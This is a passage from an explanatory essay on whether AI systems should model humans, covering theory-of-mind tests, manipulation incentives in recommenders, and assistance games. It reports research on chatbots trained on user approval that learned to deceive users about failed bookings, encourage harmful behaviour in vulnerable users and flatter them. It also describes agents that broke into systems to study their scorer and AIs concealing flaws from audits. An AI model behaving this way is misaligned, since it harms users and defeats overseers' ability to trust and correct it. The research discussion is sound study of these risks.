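Kumar and Garrabrant call this the loss of an independent audit and compare it to an exam. A student's score shows fairly well how much they know if they studied the material, but if they practised on past papers instead, it mostly shows their ability to pass exams. Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve the problem, because engineers who reject flawed designs and adjust the AI until they see no flaws are also selecting for flaws they can't see. But this selection is weaker, because it happens only when the engineers reject a design, whereas an AI with a human model can select for such flaws throughout its own search.

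Their other main worry is bugs. Suppose a programming error reverses the sign of an AI's objective. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would seek out whatever people least want. Accurate knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty AI hide what it is doing or find the mistakes its overseers are likely to make. Even if an AI correctly cares about people's values, outsiders could coerce it by threatening the people it cares about.

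These arguments concern what designers should want, but a system might benefit from a model of humans that its designers would prefer it not to have. In the transit example, the benefit depends on how the designers score the system. A model of the reviewers helps a lot if the system earns points for approval, but it doesn't help if the system earns points for short journeys in a realistic simulation.

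### Why human models are hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models is difficult. One of their four reasons is that it's unclear what to do with a system that has no such models. Even if it could prove any theorem or build things atom by atom, someone would still have to work out how to use that ability to make the future better. Another is that explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling the people who wrote them. A third is that modelling humans may be the best way to perform some tasks, such as reproducing a human skill.

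The remaining reason is that tasks contain information about the people who set them. The request for a transit system implies that there are people who need to travel, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about its designer. These clues could matter in practice because a solver can use them. For example, a student who gets 7.0003 in an exam may guess that the answer is 7 by using a simple model of examiners as people who like tidy numbers.

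Clues of this kind help with exams because a person chose the numbers, but they would be useless for predicting a protein's shape, which nobody chose. So a model of humans isn't necessarily valuable for a task just because the task leaks some information.

### Garrabrant and Shah on tasks and feedback

In February 2021 Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the question with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans. He thought a system's rating depends mainly on what its designers want it to do, and much less on who provides its training feedback. For example, in iterated amplification an AI learns from human experts who themselves have AI helpers, yet designers could use this method to build a physics system that knows little about people.

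Garrabrant replied that it matters what the feedback scores. Outcome feedback scores only the result. For example, a system that predicts protein structures can learn by comparing its predictions with structures that chemists have measured, and no one has to judge how it made those predictions. Process feedback also scores how the system reached its result, as when a physicist reads its reasoning and marks each step as sensible or not. Those marks reflect how people think, so Garrabrant argued that a system that learns from them will pick up a lot of information about humans, even if its task is pure physics.

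Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed that process feedback would multiply the information about humans in a physics system by about 10, but would add perhaps 1% in a system for sales or marketing. He said at once that he had made up the 10. Both guesses could be right if process feedback adds a roughly fixed amount of information, which is a large share of the total only when the task itself contributes very little. For example, if the physics task by itself brings in 1 unit of information about humans and the sales task brings in 1,000, process feedback adds 9 units to the physics system and 10 to the sales system.

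Designers could keep human information out of a physics system by judging only its results, but neither man was enthusiastic about this. Without guidance on how to reason, the system would have to discover its own methods through something like evolution, and its overseers might not understand them. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation, and he wanted researchers to study both because he wasn't confident which was worse.

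Since 2019, he had also changed his main reason for avoiding human models. He now thought overseers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He doubted that anyone could train a good general scientist without letting it learn from humans, because learning from them is so much easier. But he thought it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

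Shah also pointed out that the task might stop being decisive as systems become more capable. A science system that is somewhat smarter than people and knows little about them would struggle to deceive them. But as in the argument from ambition, a far more capable system with goals may seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. The view that the task decides therefore seems to work best for systems that have no goals beyond the task.

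### Four tasks in order

Shah's examples and those of Kumar and Garrabrant suggest a rough ordering of tasks by how much they call for human models, from least to most.

| Task | What a human model could add | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | Almost nothing | Compare it with a measured structure |
| Proving theorems | Hints about which proofs people would try or accept | Run a program that checks proofs |
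| Designing a transit system | Where and when people will travel, and what reviewers will approve | Ask reviewers, or build it and count passengers |
| Selling | How a particular customer would respond to an offer | Count the sales |

The order of the tasks depends on the exact wording of each one. Proving a theorem takes no knowledge of people if a program checks the proof, but it takes some if a first-year student has to follow it. A transit planner who already has a table of every journey people will make can treat the problem as geometry. If the planner has to predict whether commuters will give up their cars for a new tram, the problem is also partly about people.

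Selling differs from the other three because the result is a human decision. Judging a sales system only by its sales keeps its designers' opinions out of the feedback, but every sale still carries information about a customer. The system has to reach its goal through other people, so outcome feedback alone will train it to model them.

### Language models have human models before they have a task

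Kumar and Garrabrant expected that an AI trained on text and video made by humans would be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in an artificial environment generated by a program. Today's large language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. What people write depends on what they know, want and feel, so some information about people helps with the predictions. Developers or users decide only afterwards whether a model will work on theorems or sales.

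Language models complicate the view that an agent's task determines whether modeling other agents is useful. The training task largely determines which models of humans a language model has, while the later task determines how useful they are. A language model used to prove theorems may have little use for its knowledge of jealousy, but it still has that knowledge, and it needed no extra resources to acquire it for the new job.

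The argument shows only that language models have an incentive to learn something about people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early view that theory of mind is a by-product of learning language. Researchers have tried to measure how much the models learn. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket. Language models often do well on such questions, but they may have seen many similar stories in training, so several recent studies have made them act on what they infer.

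Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people play games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Participants played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that took account of how its past moves shaped their expectations. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 per round, not significantly different from the human result. GPT-4.1 rarely chose to work and earned 18.5, but its average rose to 27.8 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

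In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour certain names. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also beat the human average overall. The language models had the advantage of seeing the last ten rounds, which people had to remember.

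However, better scores don't always come from better predictions. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move, its average score rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek also gained a lot, though its predictions were only about as good as chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Being told to think about the employer may have helped some models mainly by stopping them from repeating the same move.

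Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally test by giving a language model a belief to produce in a character and letting it move objects and send characters from room to room. To make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for instance, the model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. They tested six models on 600 tasks and had 40 people attempt the same tasks between them. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the people, though its results varied more between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of producing a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about a matching story, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

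Cooperation can also require a player to keep track of what its partner doesn't know. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one version, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. If both know who the other is, the natural choice is "stitches", which fits both professions. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing clothes. If neither knows, the natural choice is "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

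The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match almost every time in the first two conditions, but most models managed it only 20–30% of the time when one player knew less than the other. When neither player knew, nearly all failed unless instructed to consider what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Rocca and colleagues describe this as a pilot study, with ten scenarios and no human players for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it find the expected words.

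### Whether the tests measure mentalising

In many of the failed word games, the models had worked out what each player knew but still chose different words. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a similar result for GPT-4 in a game where two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than alone. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but didn't do so when it played. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else thinks or will do. They want tests of functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on such predictions, and they found that a model can be good at either one and poor at the other.

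A model with only literal theory of mind can correctly predict what other agents will do, but it doesn't act on those predictions, so it gains nothing from them.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models infer others' mental states better when they reason at length before answering. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three sets of questions and found no consistent advantage for models that reason at length. On a set of questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 0.481 in its reasoning mode, but 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens (pieces of words) and made it answer.

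Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation itself goes wrong on hard social questions. But some of the failures may have come from a model reaching the token limit before it finished. Their standard settings limited a response to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and the wrong answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1, were concentrated between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning, based partly on a comparison of Claude with its thinking switched on and off.

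*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that most tests check whether a model behaves like a person without checking whether it computes the answer in a similar way. A model could pass by recognising familiar kinds of story, and models that pass often fail when researchers change a detail. But failing an altered story doesn't prove that a model can't represent beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many such errors to gaps in general knowledge. For example, a model that has only read about transparent bags may not realise that a character can see inside one.

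The results of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are hard to explain as memory of familiar stories, since both had to choose moves in situations the researchers had constructed. They seem to have usable models of people, at least in small, well-defined settings. It is still unclear whether they attribute beliefs as people do, but the audit problem exists either way. Someone reviewing a transit design has the same reason to worry if the system that produced it has only learned which phrases win approval.

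Theorem proving, a task near the top of the table, is an example. A language model can't improve its score by knowing what people find convincing if a program checks its proofs, but that knowledge could help it persuade a tired mathematician to accept a faulty proof.

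## Goals that depend on other agents, as means or as ends

A program that gets a tired mathematician to accept a faulty proof depends on his judgement to reach its goal. It could learn which errors he tends to miss, or keep him up later so that he misses more. Both methods need some model of him, but the first only predicts his behaviour, while the second changes it. An agent may have a reason to predict another person's behaviour, change it, do both or do neither, depending on how its goal involves that person.

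### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work out such reasons with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams represent a decision problem as variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. One variable is the agent's decision, at least one is a utility that scores the outcome, and the others describe the world. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

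The courier must guess which of two roads another driver will block. In a diagram of this problem, the driver's choice and the courier's choice each have an arrow to the delivery. No arrow runs from the driver's choice to the courier's, because the courier can't see the roadblock in advance.

A variable has value of information if the agent could expect a higher utility by observing it before choosing. To test this, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and look for a route from the variable to a utility that the decision affects. The route may follow arrows in either direction, but it must be open given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An observed variable normally closes any route that passes through it. For example, someone who can see that a road is wet learns nothing more about its grip from hearing that it rained.

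The rule is reversed where two arrows on the route point at the same variable. The route is then closed unless the agent observes that variable or one of its effects. For example, a flat tyre and a late start can each delay a van, and normally knowing about one doesn't help us predict the other. But once we know the van arrived late, learning that it started on time makes a flat tyre more likely. The driver's choice of road passes the test because it directly affects the delivery.

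A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the agent's decision. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help, then look for a chain of forward arrows from the variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender has no effect on either. Race has no value of information once the program has the school as an input, but it does have a response incentive, because it affects the school and the program relies on the school. So an agent's decision can depend on a fact about someone even if the agent would gain nothing by learning that fact.

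An instrumental control incentive exists when the agent can affect its utility by way of a variable. The definition uses a hypothetical. We keep the agent's optimal decision, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[utility, with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[utility],

where both expectations take account of what the agent has observed. The test is a chain of forward arrows from the decision through X to a utility. The courier has no such incentive over the driver's choice of road, because the courier's own choice doesn't affect it.

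Everitt and colleagues prove that if a diagram fails one of these tests, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, and that if it passes, some choice will. The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, so they can show that a predictor might help the courier but not that it is worth 2. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which variables affect each other and in which direction, and this may be difficult when one of them is a person's opinion.

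### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

In their main example, an algorithm chooses a series of posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The diagram contains these chains:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions

The algorithm observes only its model of the user's opinions. His original opinions still have value of information, because the model may leave out something that affects what he clicks on. The posts influence his opinions, and these influenced opinions affect his clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the algorithm could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

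Suppose a balanced series of posts leaves the user's opinions unchanged and gets 50 clicks, while a heated series makes him angrier, so that he clicks 70 times. An algorithm that maximises clicks will choose the heated series. It also meets the formal definition, because the same heated posts would have got only 40 clicks if they had left his opinions unchanged, as the balanced ones do.

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective so that the algorithm earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change his opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. In the example, the heated series now scores 40 and the balanced one 50. The algorithm still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it will keep showing posts that suit the user.

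The remedy works only if the predictions describe the user as he was at the start. If designers train the prediction model on people who have already read a hundred heated posts, its predictions will reflect their anger, and the heated series will score well again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

Changing the objective also has a drawback. The algorithm already observes the model of the user that determines its reward, so by the first test it would gain nothing from learning his real opinions. If the model wrongly represents him as a football fan, the algorithm has no reason to find out. It also has no reason to avoid changing his opinions by accident, which could happen if the posts with the most predicted clicks make him angrier.

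### When influence can replace information

The recommender reaches its goal through what the user does. The courier likewise depends on the other driver when it wants him to carry the parcel and can make him one offer, either cash or a favour. Suppose he is now equally likely to accept only the cash or only the favour. If delivery is still worth 10, a courier that guesses can expect 5 and one that knows which offer he will accept can expect 10, so the knowledge is worth 5.

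A courier that could make any driver accept cash would also get 10, without finding out what the driver preferred. If cash and favours cost the courier the same, knowledge and influence are substitutes. Either is worth 5 on its own, but a courier that already has one gains nothing from the other.

Knowledge adds an arrow from the driver's preference to the courier's decision, whereas influence depends on an arrow from the decision to the preference. A diagram can't contain both because they would form a loop, so we have to split the preference into two variables, as in the recommender's diagram. One is what the driver wanted at first, and the other is what he wants after talking to the courier.

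Influencing the driver usually requires a model of him too. Suppose there are two arguments for taking cash, one that works on drivers who don't trust promises and another that works on drivers who need something today. Drivers who would rather have a favour are split evenly between the two kinds. A courier that picks an argument at random will succeed with all the drivers who already wanted cash and half of the others, so its expected result is 7.5. A model that shows which argument will work raises this to 10, so it is worth 2.5. This model describes how the driver changes his mind, and the courier can use it without knowing what he wanted at first.

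An agent can use a simpler model of others when it influences them by cruder means. If the driver's employer can order him to take cash, the courier needs only a behavioural model of the driver, namely that he follows orders.

A courier that already knows what a driver wants can also benefit from changing the driver's preferences. If a favour costs the courier 4 and cash costs 1, a courier that always makes the preferred offer nets 7.5 on average. If it could make every driver prefer cash, it would net 9, minus the effort of persuasion. It should therefore spend up to 1.5 per driver on persuasion, even though it could have satisfied the preferences they already had. An agent that treats others as means has this reason to manipulate them whenever some preferences take fewer resources to satisfy than others.

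### Language models that depend on users' approval

A chatbot that learns from users' ratings is in a similar position, because its reward depends on what those users decide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such a chatbot learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 openings in total.

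| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
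| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, but every simulated user in these runs rewarded it in their ratings, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first kind of conversation with only a small share of "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement. The openings portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the researchers didn't tell it that the gameable users were gullible.

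Training picked up this advantage even though it was small. In a simplified version where each user approves of only one kind of reply, giving everyone good advice wins approval in 98 of 100 conversations, and modelling the user to tell the two groups apart raises this to 100. But the clues were already in the text the chatbot was reading, so using them took little extra work.

Chatbots can also learn from paid annotators, whom Williams and colleagues expect to be harder to exploit in this way. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share. When a user rates the reply instead, the chatbot can learn much more about the rater from the user's messages.

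The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often rated the trained chatbots no worse than the original.

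Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and fairly often it showed that it was willing to deceive users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the chatbot was manipulating people deliberately. Either way, the training seems able to produce behaviour that works like manipulation.

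These experiments are two years old and involved small models and no real users. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. They also argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate for most people, because the chatbot can target the few for whom it is. They seem right about the incentive, but we can't tell from their argument how often a chatbot would find such people in practice.

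### Later results on approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested more directly whether modelling an audience helps to win it over. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou trained one version of each model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. They trained another to also predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

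| Task | Gain from winning messages only | Gain when also predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Elections | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Social media | 4.13 | 4.97 |

The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, averaged over the two models. Learning to predict the audience's thoughts added less than one point in each task. When the two trained versions competed directly, the one without this training won more often in two of the six comparisons. Predicting thoughts may have added so little because the winning messages already contain much of the same information.

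The training also made the models less honest. El and Zou looked at ten combinations of a model and a type of harm, such as disinformation or misleading product descriptions, and the rate of harm rose in nine. Most of the rates started low. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the version that predicted thoughts, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people.

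Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, but doesn't always. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it does when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring replies. Suppose 30% of a model's replies to mistaken users agree with the mistake, but 50% of the highest-scoring ones do. Training the model towards those highest-scoring replies will then make it agree more often. In the paper's experiments, the size and direction of this imbalance before training predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift.

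This sort of sycophancy requires only a crude model of the user, because people often state the opinion they would like to hear. It has also caused problems outside the laboratory. *Position*, an August 2026 paper on language models and well-being (not the 2024 paper of the same name on theory of mind), notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. It also mentions reports of chatbots that kept affirming strange beliefs that users were frightened or unsure about, instead of suggesting ordinary explanations.

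An agent may also study whatever scores it when that isn't a user. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

### Robots that steer people into revealing a goal

The courier could use influence instead of information, but an agent can also use influence to get information. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that do this. The robot has a list of goals the person might be pursuing, and for each goal a set of ways the person might pursue it. It looks for "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The researchers measure how revealing a situation s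 is by

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals i and j,

where πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if they are pursuing goal i, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If everyone would do the same thing next, M is zero and watching the person reveals nothing.

For example, suppose a person and a robot take turns preparing either a salad or a stew, and only the person knows which. Both dishes need kale, so seeing the person fetch kale doesn't tell the robot which dish they want. The robot then fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, because putting ingredients into the pan would be a mistake if the person wanted a salad. The person now has to do something specific to one dish, and the robot can tell which it is by whether they put the kale into the pan or the bowl.

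The robot looks several moves ahead and picks actions that are likely both to help with the task and to lead the person to make a revealing choice. In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this method needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that mainly tried to gain information as fast as possible needed 7.0 extra steps, and one that acted on its current best guess about the recipe needed 11.0. In a physical trial, a robot using the information-seeking method fetched an onion for a smoothie. Its attempt to learn about the person took turns it could have used for cooking.

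The second task was hide-and-seek, where the person wanted to keep their destination secret. The robot briefly showed itself so that the person would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way they went. With real robots, it caught the person in 27 time steps on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that headed for the person whenever it saw them took 24 more.

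The evidence is limited because most of the experiments used simulated people, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with real robots. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goals. A distracted cook who put the kale in the wrong place would mislead the robot about the goal. The robot also started with a list of the person's possible goals, and such a list may be hard to write for an ordinary kitchen.

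### Assistance games

The cooking robot's success depends on what the person wants to eat, so its goal has another agent as an end. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general account of such goals. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers their goal. If a robot simply adopted that goal, it would learn to want coffee for itself after watching people get coffee in the morning. In the paper's account, the robot instead aims to get the person what the person wants.

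Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this up as a game between a person and a robot, often called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward at each step, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ's possible values and has to learn more from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when both play optimally, the robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

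For example, the robot may have to choose between two acts, one worth 10 to the person and the other worth nothing. It initially gives the first act a 0.6 probability of being the right one, so choosing that act has an expected value of 6. It then sees the person choose between the acts, and people in this situation choose correctly nine times in ten. Copying the person's choice has an expected value of 9, so observing the person is worth 3. The robot should copy the choice even when the person picks the act that seemed less likely to be right, because seeing that choice raises the act's probability from 0.4 to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%.

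But the robot should allow for the person's mistakes. Suppose it can also choose a safe act that is always worth 8.8. When the person picks the act that seemed less likely, copying them is worth only about 8.6, so the robot should choose the safe act. It can then expect about 9.1 overall, compared with 9 if it always copied. The extra 0.1 comes from modelling the person's mistakes as well as their wishes.

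Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where a robot watched someone move around a grid to learn which parts were valuable. The robot did best when it expected the person to make some mistakes. If it expected random movement, it learned nothing from watching. If it expected perfect choices, it could not distinguish between the many preferences that would have led to the same path.

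### Why the person has a reason to teach

In an assistance game, the person benefits when the robot learns, so they may act differently from someone working alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

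Without any information about θ, the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, it can infer that θ averages a sixth, so making 90 staples is worth 75 on average. Averaged over all values of θ, seeing the person's choice raises the robot's result from 50 to about 66.7, almost as high as the 67.8 or so it would get if it knew θ exactly.

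Someone whose θ is 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02 together, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would take the two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

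In a larger experiment with 500 sets of preferences, robots learned more from people who chose their actions to teach than from people who did what was best for themselves at the time. On the grid, someone acting only for themselves goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, while a teacher also visits the other good spots.

A robot can do even better by recognising that the person is teaching. To do this, it needs a recursive model of how the person expects it to interpret their actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games, which also works without assuming that the person is rational. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, which gets the person a better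 result.

### Existing preferences and future ones

The courier that wants the driver's help and the robot that wants to help someone can each gain a lot from learning what that person prefers, but they differ in what they can gain by changing those preferences. In an assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, are fixed at the start, and nothing the robot does affects them. The causal diagram therefore has no path from the robot's decision through θ to the reward, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on θ. It may still try to influence what the person does, as the cooking robot did, because doing so can reveal what the person wants.

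The result would be different if the robot's goal were to satisfy whatever the person ends up wanting. If a person values paperclips and staples equally (θ = 0.5), the robot's best result is 50. If the robot could persuade them that only staples matter, it could make 90 staples and score 90. Those staples are worth only 45 under the original preferences, so a robot whose goal is to serve those preferences has no reason to persuade the person. "Make the user happy" could describe either goal, and a designer who measures happiness at the end has probably chosen the goal of satisfying whatever the user ends up wanting.

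| Goal | Can the agent gain by learning the person's preferences? | Can it gain by changing them? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the driver to carry the parcel | Yes | Yes |
| Get as many clicks as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Get as many predicted clicks as possible | Not beyond the model it already has | No |
| Serve the person's existing preferences | Yes | No, if they would otherwise stay the same |
| Serve whatever the person comes to prefer | Yes | Yes |

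The condition in the fourth row matters because real people change their minds. Someone who decides on Monday to save money may want to spend it by Friday. A robot built to satisfy Monday's preferences would have a reason to prevent the change or talk the person out of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that θ never changes. Designers of a real assistant would have to decide which changes of mind it should accept, and learning more about the person wouldn't settle that question.

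A spiteful goal can also depend on another agent's preferences. An agent that wanted the person to get the worse of the two acts would first choose the one that seemed less likely to be right, and could expect 6. After watching the person choose, it would do the opposite and could expect 9. The spiteful agent therefore gains exactly as much from the model as the benevolent one, and it can use the same model. This symmetry is behind Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a bug that reverses the sign of an AI's objective. The spiteful agent might have more trouble getting the model, because people are unlikely to teach it what they want once they notice how it uses the answer.

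## The view that modelling minds often does not repay its cost

An agent that wants to help or harm someone has to learn what that person wants. For most other goals, knowing what people will do is enough, and an agent can often predict that from their habits or do well without predicting it. Several researchers therefore think an agent should use theory of mind sparingly, even among other agents.

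### Gurney's conditions for mentalising

Most research on theory of mind in machines is about how to implement it. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) asks when an agent in a conflict should use it. He asks this partly because of ASIST, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which researchers built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams and gave them abilities resembling theory of mind. The coaches made valuable contributions but had little use for these abilities, because people could do the experimental tasks very well without much social interaction. This result may not apply to real rescue work, where misunderstandings between team members could matter a great deal.

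Gurney's model has four inputs:

- Complexity, from 0 to 1, reflects the number of agents, what is at stake and the history of the conflict.
- Information asymmetry, from 0 to 1, is how far the agents hold different information about the conflict, each other and their intentions.
- Tractability is whether the conflict has an analytical solution, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.
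- Sophistication, from 0 to 1, combines how deeply the agent can reason about others' reasoning, how well it recognises what kind of game it is in, and how accurately it models opponents.

The agent can be wrong about whether a solution exists, and may be unable to work it out even if it does. Complexity makes this harder and sophistication makes it easier. The agent also estimates its opponent's sophistication, starting from its own and adjusting for what it observes. It begins to mentalise if

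λ₁ × asymmetry + λ₂ × (1 − A) + λ₃ × |R − 1| > threshold,

where A is how far the agent can work out the solution, R is its own sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's, and the λs are weights.

Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and two players consider themselves equally matched, so R is 1. If asymmetry is 0.5 and A is 0.9, the sum is 0.24, so the player should simply calculate. If A is only 0.3, the sum is 0.48, so the player should mentalise. The player then decides whether to accept the result. They are more likely to trust it if the opponent's behaviour gives strong signals and they are sophisticated, and less likely if the conflict is complex. If they reject it, they fall back on analysis or intuition.

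Gurney hasn't tested the model yet, and the numbers above are invented because he doesn't specify the weights and thresholds. The model covers a single encounter between two agents. He plans to use simulations to test whether an agent that mentalises only when the rule's conditions are met can understand its opponent about as well as other agents do, with less reasoning.

The formula also has some odd consequences. Gurney calls information asymmetry a necessary condition, because without it there is nothing to find out, but the formula treats it as only one term in a sum. A baffled agent that faces no asymmetry (A = 0) and thinks itself slightly cleverer than its opponent (R = 1.2) would reach 0.44 and start mentalising with nothing to learn. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying by the asymmetry might be better. He doesn't discuss very simple opponents. An agent that rates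 itself 0.8 and its opponent 0.1 has an R of 8, which adds 1.4 to the sum, so it would mentalise about an opponent that a behavioural model could probably predict.

A more basic limitation is that the inputs don't include the agent's goal, except for the stakes, which are counted as part of complexity. Gurney measures success by how accurately the agent understands its opponent, because people often act against what they know. But understanding another driver accurately doesn't help a courier who would take the same road either way.

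### Social behaviour without a model of minds

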